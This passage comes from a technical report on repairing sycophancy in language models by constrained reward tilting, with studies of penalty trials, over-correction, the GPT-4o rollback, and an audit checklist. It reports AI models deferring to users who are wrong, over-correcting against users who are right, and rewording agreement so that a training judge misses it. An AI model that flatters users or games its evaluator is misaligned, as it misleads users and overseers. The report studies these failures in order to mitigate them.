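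$$-t + (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5)\,t = -0.1\,t,$$

so it keeps falling as $t$ grows, and it has no minimum. With gradient steps of size 0.1, each tilt strength eventually rises by about 3.3 per thousand steps, while the rates stay near 23.3%, 23.3% and 53.3%. Penalties that keep growing while the measured rates stand still are therefore a strong sign of conflict. The value of the dual function is another. Minus that value is a lower bound on the divergence of any permitted policy, so if it passes 5 nats and keeps going, the limits are either impossible or extremely expensive.

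Software often searches for multipliers only within a fixed range, which hides these signs. Chittepu and colleagues use such a range because the best multiplier may not be finite otherwise. A solution at the upper end of the range is a reason to check whether the constraints conflict.

Limits that nearly conflict can also need large penalties. Wachi and colleagues bound each multiplier using any policy $\bar\pi$ that meets limit $i$ with room $\xi_i$ to spare. Written for tilt strengths, the bound is

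$$\eta_i \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi \,\|\, \tau) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{projected}} \,\|\, \tau)}{\xi_i}.$$

Suppose the limits are 21%, 21% and 61%. A policy with rates of 20%, 20% and 60% is one percentage point below each limit, which gives a bound of 4.0. The actual tilt strengths are 2.4 for agreement, 1.5 for hedging and zero for contradiction. As the margin shrinks towards zero, the bound goes to infinity.

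Constraints can conflict in the samples even when the policy can satisfy them all. Smith and colleagues explain that the sampled problem for exact targets has a finite solution only if the targets lie inside the convex hull of the sampled feature values, meaning that some mixture of the samples can match the targets and would still be able to if they moved slightly in any direction. A linear program can check this before any training. If the check fails, more samples may help, unless the features contradict each other by definition.

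Developers can keep limits from conflicting by setting each one at the base policy's own rate for that behaviour, since the base policy then meets them all. However many such limits they impose, the projected policy diverges from the trained policy no more than the base policy does. But each added limit can undo more of what training changed, and with enough of them the projection returns the base policy. Limits can conflict when they are absolute, are based on different reference models, or contain sampling errors.

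If the limits do conflict, developers have to decide which to give up, and by how much.

| Choice | Agrees | Hedges | Contradicts | KL divergence from the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original limits | 20% | 20% | 50% | – |
| Rank: meet the first two, then minimise contradiction | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.567 |
| Relax: raise every limit by the same amount | 23.3% | 23.3% | 53.3% | 0.440 |
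| Price: charge the same high price per point over any limit | 30% | 20% | 50% | 0.349 |

A fixed penalty per point puts the whole excess on agreement, because the trained policy was furthest over its limit there and allowing excess there reduces divergence the most. The relax loss squares the excess, which spreads it across the constraints. Smith and colleagues prove that as the weight on divergence falls to zero, the ideal solution reaches the smallest possible sum of squared gaps, which here gives the third row. Their loss doesn't show when the targets are impossible, so developers have to check the remaining gaps. If wrong agreement is the most serious fault, ranking the constraints fits the aim better than either automatic compromise.

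### How many constraints are practical

Khalifa and colleagues gave their GPT-2 biography model four targets at the same time.

| Subject of the biography | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

(The paper's text gives 10.0% for art before training and 20.3% for science afterwards.) All four rates moved in the right direction, and each covered between 74% and 79% of the required change in log-odds. The share was about the same when the only target was 50% women, so the extra targets didn't noticeably worsen the shortfall.

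The four targets were also unusually demanding because they add up to 100%. If the subjects don't overlap, meeting the targets would leave no room for other biographies, which made up more than half of the original output, so no finite tilt could meet all four exactly. After training, the four rates add up to 74%.

Khalifa and colleagues also combined the 50% target for women with a requirement that every biography concern a given profession. The share of women reached 37.7% for business and 36.6% for art, about the same as without the profession requirement, but only 31.9% for sports and 28.8% for science. Depending on the profession, 75% to 93% of biographies met the profession requirement.

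Smith and colleagues tested many more constraints in a simulation. Their model generated a list of independent numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, and the task was to make each number positive 80% of the time. Estimating the tilt from 100,000 samples worked well for fewer than 10 constraints, but above 30 the sampled problem usually had no solution. The relax loss removed most of the error with up to 1,000 constraints, though it moved the model further than necessary, and the excess grew with the number of constraints. It did better than the reward loss even when the reward loss used the exact tilt strengths.

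The effective sample size helps explain the failure. Each constraint in the simulation divides it by 1.36, so 100,000 samples are equivalent to about 4,600 with 10 constraints and only about 10 with 30 constraints, too few to match 30 averages.

The simulation is harder than most repairs because its 1,000 constraints require a divergence of at least 193 nats, about a thousand times that in the running example. It is easier in that the constraints are independent, so satisfying one never disturbs another. Smith and colleagues also worked with overlapping constraints when they adjusted two models that design proteins. To match the mix of structural shapes in natural proteins, they constrained 99 cumulative rates, but they had to cut these to 15 to get a solvable dual problem from 2,500 samples. With all 99, the relax loss reduced the mismatch nearly fivefold in one model and twofold in the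 other. With 15, the reward loss reduced it by factors of 2 and 1.6. The relax loss also increased the share of unusable designs, which no constraint covered.

A large number of limits is easier to handle when each applies to different prompts. If developers divide prompts into 50 groups and cap agreement separately in each, every feature is zero outside its own group. The covariances between groups are therefore zero, and the calculation splits into 50 separate searches with one variable each. Training can still link the groups, because one network has to learn all 50 corrections. The sampling problem becomes serious when many features conflict within the same response.

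### One judge for several behaviours

Developers often ask one language model to score several features of a response. If the model's general impression of the response influences every score, the scores share errors, and trade-offs between the features become harder to see.

In their work on Lagrangian Reward Augmentation, Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate responses to 1,024 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. Across all methods and penalties, the two ratings correlated at 0.73. The correlation was only 0.13 when they used two separate models, one trained to score helpfulness and the other harm. In best-of-N selection, the separate models' scores changed clearly with the penalty, while GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely moved. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini tends to merge the two qualities, and they recommend the separate models for checking constraints.

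Some of the correlation may be real, since a poor response can be both unhelpful and harmful, and a low correlation doesn't prove that separate judges are accurate. But Wachi and colleagues saw a similar effect with GPT-4 in early tests, where some safety-trained models received higher helpfulness ratings than the researchers thought they deserved. They therefore measured helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and safety on 83 adversarial ones. Using separate prompts keeps one rating from inflating the other, but it doesn't show how helpfulness and safety trade off within a response.

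Using one judge for two behaviours can hide a side effect, because the same errors affect both measurements. Suppose a judge flags one response in five for both agreement and hedging because of its style, regardless of content, and labels the rest correctly. In the hedging example, it measures 68% agreement under the trained policy and 44% under the base policy. Projecting measured agreement to 44% raises true hedging by 9.7 points, but the judge measures a rise of only 5.1. A separate hedging judge with as many false flags, on unrelated responses, would measure a rise of 7.8. The shared judge misses more because the projection makes the flagged style less common, which lowers both measured rates and offsets part of the rise in hedging.

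Auditing the rate of each behaviour separately can't give the covariance between them. People need to label both behaviours on the same responses, and then compare the covariance in their labels with the covariance in the judge's.

### Removing behaviours one by one

Methods that remove each unwanted trait separately rely on the traits being independent in some sense. Bhalla and colleagues treat the reward as a combination of scores for separate concepts, so that subtracting one concept's score removes the incentive to learn that concept. They state that this decomposition assumes the behaviours are statistically independent.

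A tilt corrects the log-probabilities by adding one term per feature, even if the features are correlated, but the results depend on whether the features are independent. If agreement and hedging were independent under the trained policy on every prompt, limiting one would leave the other unchanged, the order of imposing the constraints would not matter, and the KL divergence from imposing both would be the sum of the divergences from imposing each alone. In the hedging example, they are far from independent.

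The planted-trait experiments by Bhalla and colleagues don't settle how much this matters in practice, because they measured only how far each remedy suppressed the planted trait. One trait was cheerfulness, and measuring cheerfulness alone can't show whether removing it also made the model more formal or more willing to contradict people.

Limiting each behaviour separately also leaves their combinations uncontrolled. In the hedging example, the trained policy hedges in 16.7% of its agreeing responses. The policy that meets both limits hedges in only 9.3% of its own, because the tilt against hedging also applies when the model agrees. Its remaining mistakes therefore sound more confident than before the repair, even though both measured rates are exactly on target.

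The developers can fix this by redefining the second feature as hedging without agreement and limiting it to 30%. The closest policy then agrees and hedges in 5% of responses, agrees without hedging in 25%, hedges without agreeing in 30%, and does neither in 40%. Total hedging is still 35%, the share of hedged responses among the agreeing ones stays at 16.7%, and the divergence rises only from 0.230 to 0.239 nats.

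## Testing the repaired model

A repaired model can meet its 30% limit on the developers' own test by contradicting everyone, dodging questions or wording its agreement so that the judge misses it. Trials of agreement penalties give some idea of which problems to expect, though none trained a model with the exact penalty derived earlier.

### Trials of agreement penalties

In an early test, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) used a linear probe to find markers of sycophancy inside a reward model and subtracted the probe's score from the reward. Optimising for the new reward made several open models less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite this experiment in support of their own penalty, but it used best-of-N sampling, so it provides little evidence about what a network learns when it trains on the penalty.

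A student project at Stanford in 2026 trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a measure that it also used for testing. The training used 1,000 science questions with two possible answers, and in every prompt the user stated the wrong one. One version of the training rewarded correct answers only. Another also subtracted a language-model judge's score for how far the response deferred to the user. The project then measured the same judge's score, out of 100, on 200 new prompts. It also measured how far the model's activations on those prompts pointed in a direction that separates responses written under instructions to please the user from responses written under instructions to be honest.

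| Training reward | Correct answers | Judge's score | Internal measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +3.5 points | −3.0 | −0.06 |
| Minus judge's score, first run | +5.0 points | −4.4 | +0.29 |
| Minus judge's score, second run | +8.0 points | −7.5 | +0.22 |
| Minus judge's score and internal measure | +0.5 points | −1.7 | −2.76 |

Training with the judge's penalty lowered the judge's sycophancy score but slightly raised the internal measure, by about a tenth of the standard deviation across the original model's responses. The internal score was nearly the same (+0.32) when the original model read the new responses, so the change was in the text and not in how the retrained network processed it. The two measures therefore gave conflicting results for the same text. The last row is more worrying, because training with the internal measure in the reward lowered that measure by more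 than a standard deviation but barely changed the judge's score.

I would not read the table as evidence that the penalised models became more deferential, because they chose the user's wrong answer less often and the results cover only one model and one task.

A bigger problem with the design is that every question has two options and the user is always wrong. Rewarding the correct answer therefore already penalises agreement, and a model could get full marks by contradicting every user. The new prompts also had only wrong users, so they couldn't show whether the model was doing this.

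Bhalla and colleagues tested a sycophancy penalty in a realistic pipeline, training Llama-3.1-8B on the open Dolci data. The fine-tuned model was already very sycophantic, and preference training made little difference. Subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward returned the model to roughly its fine-tuned level. Larger penalties lowered sycophancy no further and eventually reduced general accuracy. This is about the right result for a no-amplification limit, which is set at the fine-tuned model's rate. The result is discouraging for a stricter limit, because under the tilt formula a larger penalty should keep lowering the rate. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the data contained too little signal about sycophancy. Training on fixed pairs can apply a penalty only where the two responses differ in the penalised behaviour, and few of these pairs seem to have differed clearly.

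### The missing comparison

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty they prove minimal, so they did not test whether it works better in practice than a cruder one. No such test seems to have been published since.

Any fixed penalty on agreement, applied only where the user is wrong, produces an exponential tilt if training reaches its optimum, so it gives the closest policy for whatever agreement rate it reaches. Projection could therefore have an advantage where a crude penalty reaches the wrong rate or acts on the wrong prompts. In the running example, a tilt strength of 3 instead of 1.25 would lower agreement with users who are wrong to 7% and raise the divergence from 0.184 to 0.64 nats. If the developers also left out the gate, agreement with users who are right would fall from 95% to 49%.

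Developers who try several gated penalties and keep the one that gives a 30% agreement rate should therefore also end up with the projected policy, though the closed form would get them there with fewer training runs. We don't yet know how the penalty compares with remedies that don't produce a tilt, such as steering or new data. A fair test would bring each remedy to the same agreement rate and then compare everything else that changed.

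### Over-correction

Researchers have tested more thoroughly whether remedies make models reject users who are right. In the training experiments described earlier, Ma and colleagues found that they did in most cases. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly, with a user tentatively suggesting the right answer. Models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy data accepted 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. The paper's own method, SMART, trains models on reasoning paths found by search, and these models accepted 64.8% to 79.6%.

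A low acceptance rate in this test is not always a fault. In their work on in-context updating, Shapira and colleagues argue that a change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. A user who says "I am not sure" offers little support. Corrections from a credible source make a cleaner test. Shapira and colleagues ran such a test after setting 1,000 of a model's billions of weights to zero, using only examples of sycophancy to choose the weights. They measured how far a claim still moved the model's log-odds.

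| Claim | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 (−35%) | 16.37 → 9.42 (−42%) |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 → 2.86 (−53%) | 24.86 → 18.72 (−25%) |

The useful response to evidence shrank more than the harmful one in Llama but less in Qwen, so over-correction measured on one model does not reliably predict over-correction in another.

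Prompts that reduce sycophancy can also overcorrect. *SWAY* (2026) prompts models to consider both the user's assumption and its opposite before they answer. This brought sycophancy close to zero, and the models still responded to factual evidence. But Claude Haiku began to lean against users who sounded moderately or very committed to a view.

### What OpenAI's tests missed

Ordinary release tests can miss sycophancy, as they did with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI released the update because its offline and A/B results were good, despite the expert testers' doubts mentioned earlier. According to OpenAI, several changes, including the new signal from users' ratings, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

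In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI announced a rollback of the update, broader evaluations, and more ways for users to test models before release. *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* quotes the company as later saying that its offline evaluations "weren't broad or deep enough" to catch the update's sycophancy and reports that its A/B tests lacked the right signals.

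An A/B test of this kind measures what people like at the time, and people often like agreement. The same bias would count against a repaired model, so if users slightly prefer the unrepaired one, that may only mean that the repair worked. The episode is also a reason to test long conversations and to test with memory switched on.

### An audit in order

Developers should run each test below on the base, trained and repaired models. Where possible, they should also compare the repaired model's results with those of the exact projection, which they can predict by reweighting samples from the trained model.

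1. Score agreement with a judge that played no part in training. Suppose the two judges gave similar rates for the trained model, but on the repaired model the training judge reports 30% and the new one 42%. The model has probably learned to write agreement that the training judge misses. If both report 30%, they may still share a blind spot.

2. Have people label a few hundred of the repaired model's responses, as in the earlier audit of the judge. If people find clearly more agreement than both judges do, the developers need a better judge before they train again. The labellers can record accuracy and vagueness at the same time, which the fifth test needs.

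3. Break the rates down by subject, wording and whether the model knew the answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models gave way more often when their original answer was wrong, and that step-by-step reasoning protected correct answers more than wrong ones. A fall in the overall rate can therefore hide a group that hardly moved. A group above its base rate needs its own limit. If the rate fell only on subjects used in training, the network has not generalised the correction, as happened with some of the held-out professions.

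4. Measure agreement with users who are right, including users who bring good evidence against the model's first answer. With an exact gate, the rate in the running example stays at 95%. A fall means that the gate misfires or that the network has learned to distrust users in general. Developers can tell these apart by checking prompts that the gate classified correctly. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% four times out of five takes about 430 independent prompts per model.

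5. Check the quality of the answers that don't agree. In the earlier accuracy example, half of these answers are accurate after an exact projection, but only 29% if the model turned half of its agreement into evasion. This test also catches a model that has stopped answering the question. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, had one training run collapse onto a single answer. Under one of their prompts, measured sycophancy fell by 24 points and accuracy by 25.

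6. Compare the measured divergence with the ideal. By the identity used to prove that the projected policy is closest, the repaired policy's divergence from the projected policy is

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{measured}} - 0.184 - 1.25 \times (0.30 - \text{agreement rate}).$$

A repaired model that agrees 28% of the time and diverges from the trained model by 0.90 nats has about 0.69 nats of changes that the projection didn't require. The divergence estimate can be noisy. If the log-ratio for whole responses has a standard deviation of 3 nats, 1,000 responses give a margin of ±0.19, about as large as the ideal divergence. Computing the divergence over the full next-token distribution at each step and adding up the results usually reduces the noise. Developers should also measure the divergence on prompts outside the gate, where the ideal is zero. A small divergence doesn't prove success, since rewording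 agreement so that the judge misses it can produce as small a divergence as a real repair.

7. Apply kinds of pressure that the training didn't include. The judge needs this test as well. Shapira and colleagues trained a probe to detect sycophantic answers to prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer. It was right 99% of the time on such prompts, but only 51% of the time when the user objected after the model had answered. It still ranked responses better than chance, so the threshold had failed and not the whole probe. Developers can fix that by recalibrating on the new kind of pressure.

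8. Look for other behaviours that moved, and compare them with the side effects that the covariances predicted. A predicted change belongs to the projection, and developers can prevent it with another constraint. An unpredicted one comes from the way the network generalised. Bhalla and colleagues penalised one formatting habit at a time, such as bold text or emoji, and usually saw the other habits decline too. A linear probe for one habit seemed to detect decorative style in general. Narrower features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many separate concepts, had fewer side effects but also reduced the target habit less.

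### Other remedies on the same tests

Shapira and colleagues compared prompting, steering and pruning (setting the chosen weights to zero) under several kinds of pressure. The reflective prompt asks the model to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing. The assertive prompt tells it to put truth above the user's approval. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave in to the pressure. The last row shows its accuracy on trivia questions.

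| Test | No remedy | Reflective prompt | Assertive prompt | Steering | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer or expresses doubt | 57.4% | 21.8% | 43.2% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| User wants a certain answer | 57.7% | 4.3% | 19.0% | 40.5% | 38.7% |
| User objects afterwards | 84.7% | 25.1% | 46.7% | 83.2% | 48.6% |
| User gives an argument | 89.7% | 79.2% | 89.5% | 85.3% | 55.4% |
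| *Trivia accuracy* | *62.4%* | *37.2%* | *53.6%* | *21.6%* | *61.6%* |

The reflective prompt looked best when the user gave no argument, but it lost that advantage when the user added even an empty one, such as "the wording rules out the other choices". It also lowered trivia accuracy by 25 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same prompt barely reduced sycophancy under the first kind of pressure, from 51.3% to 48.3%. Pruning was the most robust across the tests and reduced accuracy only slightly, but it also weakened the response to reliable sources.

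None of these remedies consistently reduced other forms of sycophancy, such as excessive validation of the user. Steering made one form worse. Llama reversed 66% of its moral judgements under pressure, up from 33% without steering.

How well steering works depends on where and how developers apply it. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) got its best results by steering attention heads, which cut the share of correct answers abandoned after a challenge to 34.4% and 25.0%. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no direction that worked in either of its models. It also cites a more promising study that steered models towards doubt or scrutiny instead of directly against sycophancy. This reduced sycophancy 68–98% as much as direct steering did and preserved accuracy when the user was right, as a gate is meant to do.

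Mytsyk and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of training methods. They trained SmolLM3-3B on 800 true/false questions and tested it on 100 others, with and without a user's opinion in the prompt. Their own method doesn't need to be given the correct answers. It samples 64 responses to a question, each with a prediction of how people would answer, and rewards answers that are more common than predicted. Pinpoint tuning, one of the alternatives, retrains only the attention heads that seem responsible for sycophancy.

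| Method | Answers changed, plain prompt | Answers changed, prediction prompt | Accuracy with the user's opinion, plain prompt | Training compute (10¹⁷ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for surprisingly common answers | 4% | 7% | +13 points | 9.37 |
| Synthetic training data | 1% | 2% | +22 points | 0.11 |
| Pinpoint tuning | 3% | 19% | +19 points | 0.11 |
| SMART | 17% | 16% | No change | At least 1.10 |
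| Reward for correct answers | 5% | 2% | +17 points | 6.85 |

Before training, the model changed 23–24% of its answers under the plain prompt. Training on synthetic data, in which the user's opinion carries no information about the right answer, did at least as well as any other method and used about an eightieth of the first method's compute. With 100 test questions and one run per method, differences of a few points mean little. But pinpoint tuning clearly failed under the second prompt, where its accuracy fell by 12 points. SMART's weak result is less certain because Mytsyk and colleagues had to reconstruct the method.

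The comparison includes no explicit penalty for agreement. The nearest equivalent is the reward for correct answers, because when a user is wrong about a true/false question, the correct answer is also the one that disagrees with the user. The score also counts every change of answer as sycophancy, so a model that ignored users completely would score perfectly. Synthetic data may need the fewest resources of the remedies here, but this test can't show whether it makes a model too reluctant to change its answers.

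Repairing the preference data can have an even larger effect. When Blank and colleagues swapped the teacher models, the student abandoned 0.6% of its correct answers. This is so far below the base policy's 12% that the student needs the same check for over-correction.

Adding good examples to otherwise faulty data is less reliable. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model on arithmetic problems in which users who proposed an answer were always right. The model learned to confirm wrong answers too, including on capital cities and medical advice. Mixing in examples that corrected users about capital cities was not enough to prevent this. Penalising KL divergence from the original model on those examples looked more promising, as did removing the part of each training update that conflicted with them, though results varied widely between runs.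 Only corrections about the arithmetic itself prevented sycophancy on the arithmetic problems.

The student project had the opposite imbalance because its users were always wrong. Developers who train with an agreement penalty can avoid both problems by including prompts on many subjects in which the user is right, and penalising only divergence from the trained model on them. The projection leaves the policy unchanged for those prompts, so the trained model's own responses are the correct target.
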